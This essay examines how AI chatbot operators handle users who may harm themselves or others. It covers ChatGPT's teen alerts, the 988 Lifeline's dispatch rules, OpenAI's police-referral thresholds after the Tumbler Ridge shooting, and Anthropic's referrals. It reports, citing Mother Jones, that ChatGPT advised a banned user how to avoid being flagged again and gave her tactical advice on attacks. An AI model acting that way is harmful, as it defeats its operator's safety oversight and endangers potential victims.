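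The clearest evidence on the alerts comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute. Its testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent, and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that no parent account received an alert. Fowler, who wrote about the tests for the institute, says some of these conversations lasted an hour. In one, the tester wrote of needing to make a plan "to end it". Four alerts did arrive during the wider testing, all for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects.

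OpenAI objected that alerts can take several hours to start working after a family links its accounts. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report, quotes a spokesperson as saying that most of the tests may have begun and ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that none of the test accounts had produced a timely alert.

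The delay could explain many of the failures, but it is itself a serious weakness, because a parent may link accounts in response to something alarming that happened that afternoon. The institute also inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. Four alerts are thin evidence for that, and older accounts had also given the system more chances to react. If the institute is right, the alerts will miss a teenager who mentions suicide to ChatGPT for the first time, even if the teenager says it plainly.

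None of this helps a teenager whom ChatGPT treats as an adult. Over a week, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched the accounts to teen mode. It would treat a suicidal child on such an account as an adult, with no parent to alert and almost certainly no trusted contact.

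### Emergency services and suicidal adults

OpenAI's August 2025 position on the police appears still to hold for adults. In its guidance on Trusted Contact, OpenAI tells anyone worried about immediate safety to call emergency services themselves, and mentions no case in which it would call for them. Altman wrote that "threats to someone's life" might go to human reviewers, which could include threats to the user's own life, but human review is not the same as referral to the police. Some of the roughly 200 police referrals from the third quarter of 2026 could have concerned suicide, but Bot Mutiny found no breakdown of them.

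Alerting a friend may still lead to a police visit. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) summarises two studies of people whom crisis counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. Counsellors sent emergency services in 44% of cases when the person at risk called. When a worried friend or relative called, somebody contacted emergency services in 58% of cases. A frightened sister who receives a two-sentence alert and no transcript may well call 911, and she would have less information to give the dispatcher than OpenAI had. The police could then visit the user even though OpenAI had chosen not to call them.

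### How the 988 Lifeline decides

The 988 Lifeline is a network of more than 200 independently run local centres that follow a common policy. Its *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. If the person has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days, the counsellor must carry out a full safety assessment. If the person has done something to harm themselves that day, the counsellor must find out whether an attempt is under way.

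When the risk is imminent, the counsellor first tries to involve the person in keeping themselves safe, using the least invasive measure that will work, such as a written safety plan, a friend who comes over, or a visit from a mobile crisis team. The policy allows the counsellor to send emergency services against the person's wishes only as a last resort, when the person won't or can't act to stay safe or an attempt has begun, but in those cases it requires the counsellor to send them.

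Counsellors must have a supervisor available at all hours, and a supervisor must review every emergency dispatch, ideally within 72 hours. The centre must also find out whether responders reached the person and, if it can't confirm this, record what it did.

An AI operator could copy much of this. An assistant can ask the same two questions, and a company can keep a supervisor on call. The last resort is harder to copy, because a counsellor decides on it during a live conversation, after less drastic suggestions have failed. OpenAI's reviewers read a conversation that may have ended an hour earlier, and the published steps don't include speaking to the user.

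#### How often counsellors send help

Drapeau, who works for the organisation that runs the Lifeline, compiled figures from centres that reported on imminent risk between late 2019 and 2023. The centres answered 1,968,317 calls and sent emergency services in 38,759 cases, or 2.0%.

| Outcome of the dispatch | Number | Share of dispatches |
|---|---|---|
| Caller agreed to it | 16,779 | 43% |
| Caller did not agree | 16,402 | 42% |
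| Responders could not find the caller | about 5,580 | 14% |

Fewer than one call in 100 therefore ended with a dispatch that the caller was known to have opposed or not agreed to. The 988 Lifeline states on its website that callers consent to more than half of dispatches. In these figures, callers consented to slightly more than half if people whom responders couldn't find are excluded, and to half or fewer if they are included.

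The data are incomplete because only some centres took part. Those centres also recorded emergency dispatches and imminent risk separately, which may have caused confusion. Drapeau told CBS News that the numbers might change with complete reporting, but that the vast majority of calls clearly don't involve emergency services.

Centres have also differed in how often they send help. Among four that the Lifeline examined in 2007, one sent help in 0.5% of calls and another in 8.5%. Some may have had more callers in acute danger, but a caller's chance of a visit probably also depended on who answered the phone. An AI operator with a single review team could be more consistent if it trained its reviewers well.

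Crisis counsellors once intervened too little. In 2003 and 2004, researchers listened in on calls to American crisis centres and heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in only six of them. In eight cases the callers changed their minds, but in ten the counsellors did not attempt a rescue. According to Drapeau, the Lifeline wrote its rules on imminent risk in response. The current policy is partly a correction for this inaction, which OpenAI's rule for adults would permit.

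#### The objection to sending help without consent

Critics want the 988 Lifeline to stop sending anyone to callers against their wishes. *The Problem with 988* (2024), by Trans Lifeline, a crisis line run by and for transgender people, calls for investment in support that depends on consent and doesn't punish people for asking for help. The 988 Lifeline accepts that contact with emergency services can be traumatic and dangerous for some people.

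Fear of a visit also extends well beyond the callers who get one. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that calling 988 would bring law enforcement and 23% worried that they might end up in jail. ChatGPT users with the same fears would presumably write less about suicide, giving the assistant fewer chances to persuade them to get help. This is the best argument for OpenAI's restraint. Its strength depends on how many people keep quiet and how much the conversations help, and nobody has measured either for chatbots.

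If OpenAI sent help to 2% of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal intent, it would request 24,000 visits a week worldwide, compared with about 15 police referrals now. The 2% rate may not apply, because people who call a crisis line differ from people who confide in a chatbot. Even a rate a hundred times lower would mean 240 visits a week, and OpenAI would need arrangements with emergency services in dozens of countries.

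### Facebook's referrals

Facebook has shown that a technology company can alert emergency services when a user may be suicidal. In November 2017 it announced that software would look for signs of suicide risk in posts and live videos and flag the most worrying for its reviewers, who could then ask local responders for a welfare check, a visit to see whether the person was safe. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg said that this had helped responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide.

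Users couldn't opt out, and Facebook didn't run the programme in the European Union, where privacy law is stricter. In 2019 the biostatistician Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous criticised the company's lack of transparency and argued that it should meet the standards of medical research. The figure of 3,500 illustrates their point because it doesn't show how many of those people were in danger, how many visits went badly, or how many users at risk the software missed.

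Facebook also had advantages that a chatbot operator lacks. Many of its users give their real names and list their relatives, and friends who see a worrying post can report it. When a user writes only to ChatGPT, OpenAI may be the only party that knows, which makes its position harder to defend in one respect.

### How each failure would show

The self-harm route can fail at several points, and different information would reveal each failure.

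| Failure | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Nobody to alert | The share of flagged users with no trusted contact or linked parent |
| An abusive contact or parent | Users who remove the contact or unlink soon after an alert, and complaints to support staff |
| A late review | The time from the flagged message to the delivered alert, especially in the slowest cases |
| A contact who doesn't act | Whether the contact opened the alert and reached the user |
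| A danger that software or reviewers missed | Tests with simulated users, and deaths or injuries that families report |
| A wrong location | Visits at which responders find nobody |

OpenAI could publish the first and third of these now, because it must already hold the data. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked for much the same information in August 2026: how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take, and how often the system fails to send one. An average review time would not be enough. If 95% of reviews finished within an hour, the average could look acceptable even though the rest took until morning.

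Abuse would be the hardest to detect. A controlling partner could pressure a user into naming them as the trusted contact, and an alert would then give the partner something to use in a quarrel or a custody case. The user might respond by removing the contact, but might just as easily stop mentioning suicide to ChatGPT, which would look to OpenAI like recovery. OpenAI allows only one contact per account. Letting users name a second would help, as would asking them privately, after an alert, whether it had made things better or worse.

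An operator needs a user's location only if it sends someone, but finding the user would quickly become a problem. Responders failed to find the person in about one in seven of the Lifeline's dispatches, even though a counsellor had spoken to the caller. Texts are harder to locate than calls. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Lifeline was still routing texts and chats by area code or zip code in March 2026, while it generally routed calls by approximate location. People keep their phone numbers when they move, so a student in Boston with a Texas number could reach a counsellor in Texas. An operator that relied on a billing address could send the police to the student's parents' home.

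The Lifeline at least learns of these failures, because its centres must check whether help arrived. OpenAI's published procedure ends when the alert goes out. If the alert included a link for the contact to confirm they had reached the user, reviewers would know when to try again, and the responses would show over time how often a message to a friend leads to a conversation.

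## When a user may harm someone else: whether to call the police

OpenAI tells a friend about a suicidal adult only if the adult chose that friend in advance. When an adult seems likely to attack someone, OpenAI's staff decide whether to tell the police, and the user has no say. In June 2025, staff reviewed the account of a user who later killed eight people and decided that it did not meet the company's threshold for telling the police.

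### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI set out its procedure on 28 April 2026, eleven weeks after those killings.

| Stage | Question | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Might this account or conversation involve violence? | Human review |
| Contextual review | Did the user break the rules, and might they act? | Dismissal, a ban or closer review |
| Ban | Does the offence warrant one? | Loss of access, with a right of appeal |
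| Deeper investigation | How high is the overall risk, under structured criteria? | Referral or no referral |
| Referral | Is there an imminent and credible risk of harm to others? | A report to the police |

The two questions in the contextual review can have different answers. A user who asks for help writing a threatening letter to a former landlord breaks the rules but may never go near him. Another user may be dangerous without breaking any rule, for example by writing about a colleague every night with growing hatred but never asking for help. A ban deals only with the rule violation, and OpenAI says that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user. If staff are worried enough to close an account but not to report it, they probably won't find out what the person does next, because the company can no longer see what the user writes.

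OpenAI has changed the wording of the last test. In August 2025 it said it "may" refer a case to law enforcement if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026 it said "we notify law enforcement" when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. This reads more like a commitment, although staff still decide what counts as imminent and credible. The newer version also omits "serious physical", so read literally it would cover a threat to ruin somebody's reputation, which OpenAI presumably didn't intend.

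A case can meet the test even if the user never mentions a target, a means or a time. That is sensible, since people seldom describe a whole plan in one place, but it makes imminence hard to judge. A reviewer who doesn't know when an attack might happen has to infer imminence from other signs, such as the user giving away possessions. OpenAI hasn't published the structured criteria that guide this inference. The invented message about killing a brother-in-law "this weekend" gives a target and a time, so it easily counts as imminent, but whether it is credible would depend on the rest of the conversation.

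For teenagers with linked accounts, the parental alert that Constantin describes is a step between banning the user for violence and calling the police. It doesn't require anyone to conclude that an attack is near, so it can reach someone much earlier than a police referral would. Adults have no equivalent, because OpenAI describes its Trusted Contact feature only for suicide and self-harm. A friend could sometimes calm an angry user before anyone needs to call the police, but the friend or parent may also be the person in danger.

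### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025.

#### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the user's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but, in O'Leary's words, "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". A spokesperson told The Verge that the logs had shown no active or imminent planning of violence.

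A police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. OpenAI then had a second account to report, which it discovered only after the attacker's name became public, even though it has a system for spotting banned users who return.

O'Leary wrote that, under its revised protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police "if it were discovered today". She promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on how sensitive the automated flags are. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

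#### What others allege

O'Leary's letter doesn't identify who made the decision in June 2025 or mention any disagreement. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some safety staff wanted to alert the police and the company decided against it. British Columbia goes further in a lawsuit filed on 21 September 2026, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled those staff (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*). The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the same newspaper. They are the only public source for the claim, and the province's lawyers have not yet put them before a court.

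The first detailed description of the chats appeared on 24 September in the American magazine Mother Jones. Its reporter, Mark Follman, said he had reviewed significant portions of the attacker's ChatGPT history. He said it included long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious, and uploaded images of deadly violence and self-harm. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) reports that the magazine did not disclose its sources and that OpenAI had not answered requests for comment.

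By Follman's account, OpenAI closed the first account after the user sought advice on mass-killing scenarios set in a famous shopping mall. She told ChatGPT about the ban from the second account, and it advised her on how to avoid another flag. It refused some of her later requests and answered others with tactical advice. OpenAI did not answer when Follman asked whether its systems ever flagged the second account. If they did, someone at the company may have had a second chance to call the police; otherwise, the ban left a dangerous user in a new account that the company had not connected with her record.

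The mall was a real and identifiable target, but she attacked somewhere else. A warning to the mall's owners would have protected nobody in Tumbler Ridge, whereas a report to the police would have given them a person to look for, wherever she meant to go. An operator that usually can't identify victims can still often tell the police which account is worrying, and they can trace its owner.

Few outsiders can check any of this. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that in October the company asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner requiring it to produce certain documents. The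 RCMP say every company they approached has complied with their requests, so investigators probably have the conversations, but they have not released them.

#### An attack more than seven months away

Going by the dates alone, OpenAI's staff may have applied their test correctly, because the attack came more than seven months after the ban and "imminent" doesn't ordinarily mean that far off. If they did, the main fault was in the test.

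Imminence is a reasonable condition for sending police to force their way into someone's home immediately. It works badly for planned attacks, because the person may prepare for months, and an operator that waits until the attack is close may no longer be able to see what the user is doing. Threat assessors look for signs that someone is moving towards violence, even if they can't tell when it would happen. Follman's description fits at least two of the warning behaviours that Meloy and colleagues list. The fantasies about mass killing suggest fixation, and the wish for notoriety may point to identification with earlier attackers. An assessor would probably have wanted to know more about this user in June 2025. But many teenagers write horrible things, and the signs are easy to see once the outcome is known.

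OpenAI has kept the word "imminent" in its test for reporting users but relaxed the evidence it requires. In February, its spokesperson said the June account had not met the standard of "imminent and credible risk", and in April the company used the same phrase for its current test. O'Leary says the account would now meet that test. So either OpenAI now counts a risk as imminent even when the user waited more than seven months, or its staff give imminence less weight than the wording suggests. Either way, users can't tell from the policy which conversations OpenAI will report.

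O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", which probably means before the attack. Her letter doesn't mention any review of accounts that the company had already banned under the old criteria. Such a review in the autumn of 2025 might have led OpenAI to report this user to the police before the attack.

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 5 March 2026) reported that Solomon wanted OpenAI to look again at everything it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to tell the RCMP. The result would be the best available evidence of how many more people OpenAI would report to the police under a lower threshold. If ten flagged accounts looked like the attacker's, OpenAI should have reported them all, but if ten thousand did, the police would have received 9,999 other names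 along with hers. Neither OpenAI nor Ottawa appears to have published a figure. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report, according to *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (meadowlakeNOW, 2026).

#### What the police already knew

CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that the police had dealt with the attacker several times before the shooting and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. OpenAI would have known this only if she had mentioned it, and the police apparently knew nothing about her chats.

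Combining the two records can change an estimate greatly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one referred user in 100 would go on to attack somebody, and that earlier apprehensions of this kind are ten times as common among those users as among the others. Before the police check their files, the odds of an attack are 1 to 99. A match has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it raises the odds to 10 to 99 and the probability from 1% to about 9%. Most people with such a history never attack anyone, and about nine in ten of the matches would still be harmless, but an officer who can visit only a few people could start with the matches.

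This is a reason to set a lower threshold for calling the police than an operator might choose if it assumed its own evidence had to prove the danger. The argument depends on the police checking their files and responding in proportion. If they treat every report as an emergency, a lower threshold would mostly frighten more users.

A call in June 2025 might have changed nothing. The campus police let Poddar go despite his psychologist's warning, and he later killed Tarasoff. Canadian officers who already knew this teenager might have made a similar decision, and they could hardly have detained her until February over messages to a chatbot. But they could have asked about weapons in the home, talked to her family and former school, and taken the next incident more seriously. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting, and survivors and victims'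 families make a similar argument in 37 lawsuits, according to The New York Times (2026). OpenAI could have warned the police, but it is much less certain that a warning would have prevented the shooting.

### Two referrals by Anthropic

Anthropic called the police about two users within six weeks in 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reconstructs both cases from news coverage of the police records.

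On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. At 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, Anthropic told the San Francisco police that he intended to kill its employees. It also banned his account. The man told the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking. By 4 September the police had not arrested him and he faced no charges.

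The other case began about six weeks later in Bonita Springs, Florida, when a 30-year-old woman wrote to Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a review team read them, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home. She is charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Wilkins adds that she apparently did not know Anthropic's employees could read it.

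Both cases were easier than the one OpenAI faced in June 2025. Each user reportedly stated an intention in the first person, named a target and claimed to have a weapon. A therapist in California who heard either statement from a patient would have had to take it seriously, although a sheriff's office is a less specific target than a named man. The public descriptions of the Tumbler Ridge chats mention fantasies and scenarios, but no plain statement of intent before the ban. It is therefore hard to tell from Anthropic's two calls what it would have done with that account.

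How credible the users' explanations are depends on who they thought would read their messages. A man who threatens Anthropic's chief executive in Anthropic's own product may well expect somebody at the company to read it. His message is closer to a threat sent to its target, and people send those to frighten, to provoke or as a bad joke. A diary has no reader, so the Florida woman had nobody to frighten. She may only have been venting, but people also record real plans in diaries.

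The outcomes don't show whether either user was dangerous. The San Francisco user may not have been charged because of a lack of evidence. The felony charge in Florida concerns what the woman wrote, so prosecutors may not need to prove that she would have attacked anyone. More generally, no attack occurs if a police visit prevents one or if the user was never going to attack, so an operator can't count its successes by counting referrals that no attack followed.

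Anthropic's spokesperson described the San Francisco case as the company's safeguards working as intended, but nearly four days passed between the message and the call, which is hard to reconcile with that description. The reports don't establish when the software flagged the message or when a person first read it, and new information may have arrived over the weekend. But if the invented user had written on a Thursday night that he would kill his brother-in-law that weekend, a call made after the same delay would not have reached the police until Monday afternoon.

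The company also refused to show officers the messages, citing its own policy, according to the Standard's reporting cited in The American Prospect. The magazine calls this "pre-crime policing" and objects that Anthropic reported a user for what he wrote, then withheld the evidence. There is a reasonable argument for withholding the messages, and the dissenting judges in *Smith v. Jones* would likewise have released only the psychiatrist's opinion. But that psychiatrist had examined the man and could defend the opinion in court. A company's reviewer has only the text, so police who can't see it have to take the reviewer's word or wait for a court order, and they can't judge for themselves whether the message was a joke.

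Anthropic had an unusual interest in the San Francisco case because the people in danger were its own staff. It could warn them directly, which operators usually can't do for a threatened stranger. It also had reason to be nervous. Brinsa cites reports that, days later, security guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said an executive would be killed. Outsiders can't tell from a single case whether the company would have responded more slowly to an identical threat against a stranger, or judged it less credible.

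### What the counts leave out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, governments sent it 146 requests for the content of users' accounts and 620 for other data, according to OpenAI's transparency page. At those rates, OpenAI volunteers cases to the police nearly three times as often as governments ask for content. The ratio is rough because the periods differ and one request can cover several accounts, but it suggests that the company's own judgment now matters more than court orders in deciding whose conversations come to police attention.

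Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI's announcement links to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference. Whether more than 200 referrals produced a good record depends on how many others helped and how much harm each prevented, but OpenAI gives no outcomes for the rest.

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, with an update every six months. The company says it will explain how it detects and investigates cases, give anonymised examples and include relevant data. Readers will learn little from the number of referrals unless OpenAI also reports how many accounts it banned for violence but didn't refer, because the Tumbler Ridge attacker was in that group. The most useful addition would be what the police found. If the report showed, for example, that police visited 150 of the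 200 people referred and considered five dangerous, readers could begin to judge OpenAI's threshold for referral. OpenAI can publish that only if police forces share it, and they may have good reasons not to discuss open investigations.

Anthropic has made at least two referrals to the police. The public knows about these two through police records and journalists, but a referral that led to no further action would probably not have become public.

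### What companies publish about the decision

Brinsa objects that somebody decided each message was serious enough to report, and that Anthropic's policies don't explain who decides, how fast, by what test, or what happens to conversations that don't meet it. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent in either case. Anthropic's policies set out only what the company may do. OpenAI has published more, including the order of its stages and the wording of its final test.

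*AI Accomplices?* is a wider comparison of what Anthropic, the Chinese company Baidu and Meta disclose about how they handle violent content. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor at George Washington University, and Michael Moreno, formerly a researcher there, wrote the paper. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it on 23 November 2026. Brinsa presents it as a search for the same chain of decisions, from the first flag to the call to police.

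AI companies don't all have the same power to act on a threat. Anthropic runs Claude on its own systems and can read a flagged conversation. Meta has released some of its models, including Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. When another business runs one of those models, that business is the operator, and Meta may never see a threat that a user types. If people run the model on their own computers, nobody else sees the threat. A strict rule for referring users of hosted assistants to the police could therefore push some of the most careful planners towards software that no one monitors, although many users in a crisis would probably keep using the app they already have.

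### What a usable threshold specifies

Governments want operators to do more. On 3 December 2026, the coalition Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, urging them to expand their safeguards against people who use chatbots to plan shootings, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). Under that pressure, an operator might simply report more people, because failing to report someone who then carries out an attack brings lawsuits and an apology from the chief executive, while a needless police visit seldom makes the news.

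Restricting who may use chatbots wouldn't resolve this. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology policy legal clinic, points out that such restrictions don't specify what a company must do once its systems detect alarming behaviour. A written threshold could specify that, but it would have to cover more than the wording of the test.

The criteria should assess how serious a danger is separately from how soon it may occur. If a user seems about to attack, the operator should make an emergency call. If the danger is serious but doesn't seem imminent, the operator could send a report to a police threat assessment team, which can check its records and speak to the family before anyone visits the user. The June 2025 account might have fitted the second description. With only one threshold, staff had to choose between calling the police about an attack that wasn't imminent and telling nobody.

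Short phrases such as "imminent and credible" don't give reviewers enough guidance on their own. OpenAI could publish worked examples for them, like those in its Model Spec, with invented users and brief reasons for referring one to the police, banning another, and taking no action against a novelist. It could also give the same cases to several reviewers separately and publish how often they agree. If they often disagree, whether a user is reported to the police depends largely on which reviewer gets the case. A determined attacker might learn from the examples what to leave out, so OpenAI would have to keep some signs private, but it could still publish the general standard.

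Somebody must also have the authority to decide whether to call the police. British Columbia alleges that executives overruled the people who had assessed the case. Whether or not that is true, an operator could prevent it by letting a senior safety officer make a referral without executive approval and requiring anyone who blocks a referral to write down why. Executives have a legitimate role in setting policy, but they have a commercial interest in the outcome of individual cases because users may leave a service that reports people.

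After Tumbler Ridge, Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed a protocol under which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. Outside experts would have no stake in the product and would know local services. But more strangers would read private messages, and a panel that meets only on weekdays couldn't respond to a threat on a Saturday. A workable compromise is for company staff to decide urgent cases and for outsiders to review less urgent ones and a sample of the cases staff dismissed. When the threat is against the company's own employees, an outsider should confirm the decision as soon as possible, without delaying an urgent call to the police.

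A deadline matters most for the cases the current test is meant to catch. OpenAI aims to review a possible suicide in under an hour before it alerts a trusted contact, but its April account of the violence procedure contains no such target. Response time should be measured from when the software flags a conversation. If it is measured from when a reviewer opens the conversation, a message can wait in the queue for three days and the company will still record a fast response. The Pulitzer Center's account of OpenAI's overstretched reviewers suggests that most of the delay may occur in the queue.

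It is often unclear who should receive a report. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police after ministers asked for them, which means that OpenAI had lacked contacts the ministers considered basic. OpenAI has users in most countries, and in some of them a call to the police could put a user in more danger than the user poses to anybody else. A rule needs to specify a contact for each country and what staff should do where no police force can be trusted with the report. The American system for reporting child sexual abuse material is a partial model. Companies send reports to one national clearing house, which passes them on, so a reviewer doesn't have to work out which county a user lives in. A clearing house for threats of violence would have to move much faster and would receive many more ambiguous cases, because an abusive image is itself evidence of a crime and an angry sentence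 usually isn't.

The operator should send the police enough of the conversation to tell a joke from a plan. That might be the threatening passage, the messages around it and any sign that the user was joking or writing fiction. A one-line summary is too little for this, and the full history could include a year of unrelated private conversations.

An operator has to record every decision about whether to refer a case to the police, including decisions not to. Otherwise it can't review old cases when its criteria change, or recognise that a new account belongs to somebody it nearly reported. The record should include the reasons for the decision, who made it, and whatever the police later report back. Crisis centres in the 988 network must find out whether responders reached a caller, and a company could at least ask the police whether they reached a user. An independent auditor could then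 compare the cases that were referred with those that nearly were. These files will contain sensitive material about people who have done nothing, so the operator also needs to set a date for deleting them.

Appeals are harder to arrange for police referrals than for bans, because a banned ChatGPT user can ask for the account back, but no appeal can undo an arrest or a visit from armed officers. The operator often can't notify the user beforehand either, because a warning might prompt a dangerous person to act. It can notify them later, once the police agree it is safe, and let them explain what they meant. If reviewers then conclude that the message was a joke or a diary entry, the operator should restore the account and send a correction to everyone who received the report. Otherwise the police may keep the user on record as a possible attacker.

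## When suicidal and violent intent occur together or one turns into the other

Some people want to die and also want to kill somebody else, either at the same time or within days of each other. If an operator follows its self-harm procedure with such a user, it doesn't tell the police, and the other person stays unprotected. If it follows its violence procedure, it may close the user's account, and the police may send armed officers who don't know that the user is suicidal.

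People already treated self-harm and aggression differently before chatbots existed. *The Co-occurrence of Self-Harm and Aggression* says people tend to see self-harm as a sign of distress and respond with care, but see aggression as an offence and respond with containment and punishment. Researchers have also mostly studied the two separately. They use the term "dual harm" when the same person does both.

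### Forms of overlap

In a murder-suicide, someone kills another person and then themselves. *Characteristics of homicide followed by suicide incidents in multiple states, 2003–04* (Bossarte, Simon and Barker, 2006) examines such cases in American records of violent deaths. About 58% of the victims were the killer's current or former partner, and about 92% of the killers were men. Of the men who killed a partner, roughly 31% also killed themselves.

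A man's threats of suicide can be a warning that his partner is in danger. *Risk factors for femicide-suicide in abusive relationships* (Koziol-McLain et al., 2006) compared women whose partners had killed them and then themselves with abused women who had survived. Earlier suicide threats by the man were linked to murder-suicide in particular. The finding concerns men who were already abusive, so it provides little evidence about suicidal people in general.

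Many mass attackers expect to die. The criminologists Jillian Peterson and James Densley compiled a database of 172 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. About 30% had been suicidal beforehand, and another 39% were suicidal during the attack. Only the first group could have been identified as suicidal before the attack, and the researchers had to judge people's states of mind afterwards, when dark remarks look more significant. In a 2021 study of 170 of the shooters, Peterson, Densley and colleagues found that nearly half had told someone of their intent. Those who did were more likely to have been suicidal or to have had counselling.

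Elizabeth Mall, a bystander injured in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, is suing over ChatGPT's conversations with the accused gunman, a student. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Mall, 2026) alleges that he told ChatGPT he was lonely and depressed and asked many questions about suicide, but that it referred him to a hotline only twice. He also allegedly asked whether a suicide would make the local news, and discussed school shootings in other chats. Mall says ChatGPT never connected these subjects. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesman told the Associated Press, in a statement carried by PBS, that ChatGPT had given factual answers available elsewhere and had not encouraged harm. A suicidal person might ask about news coverage to spare their family, so the question alone proves little. It could also suggest a wish for notoriety if the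 person has shown an interest in school shootings.

Some suicidal people try to make the police kill them. *Suicide by Cop* (Hutson et al., 1998) examined about ten years of shootings by Los Angeles County sheriff's deputies and put 11% in this category. These people have to threaten someone else, so software could easily detect the threat and miss the suicidal intent behind it.

Delusions can lead to either kind of harm. Someone who believes that a relative is poisoning them may attack in supposed self-defence or die trying to escape. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, came to regard Google's Gemini chatbot as his wife, and his family is now suing Google. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* reports that he had planned an attack at Miami International Airport. According to Court Watch's account of the complaint, his "operations"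 failed, he became more desperate to join the chatbot, and he died by suicide on 2 October 2025. In the Washington case of *Volk v. DeMeerleer*, the patient's thoughts had moved the other way, from suicide to homicide.

### Most suicidal people never attack anyone

Nearly all suicidal people are a danger to nobody else, but these cases can give a badly mistaken impression of them. In the early 1990s, researchers estimated that murder-suicide killed 1,000 to 1,500 Americans a year. At most half of those who died, or 750, were the killers, while about 30,000 Americans died by suicide each year. More than 97% of suicides therefore did not involve killing anyone else.

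Even if most mass shooters are suicidal, almost no suicidal people carry out mass shootings. In recent federal surveys, more than ten million American adults a year report seriously considering suicide. If ten suicidal people carried out mass shootings every year, which is well above the average in Peterson and Densley's data, that would be about one in a million.

The largest study of the link between self-harm and violent crime followed about 1.8 million people in Sweden for an average of 8.1 years. Sahlin and colleagues (2017) compared the 55,185 people (3.0%) who had received clinical care for self-harm with everyone else. Those treated for self-harm were convicted of violent crimes at 4.9 times the rate of the others. After the researchers adjusted for psychiatric illness and socioeconomic status, the ratio fell to 1.8.

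The adjusted ratio comes closer to showing whether self-harm itself adds to the risk of violence. In a press release quoted by ScienceNordic, Sahlin said the researchers had found no support for the idea that self-harm causes violent crime. An operator trying to predict violence would use the crude ratio, because its users' other problems also affect their risk. It would also need to know how common violent crime convictions are among people without a history of self-harm. If 2% of them were convicted over the period (an invented figure), only about 9% of people with such a history would be.

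Violent crime is also a far wider category than murder. Suppose the ratio of 4.9 also applied to murderous intent, and one user in 100,000 had such intent in a given week. Among users who had harmed themselves, about five in 100,000 would have it. An operator that reported every user who had self-harmed as a possible killer would make roughly 20,000 false reports for each true one.

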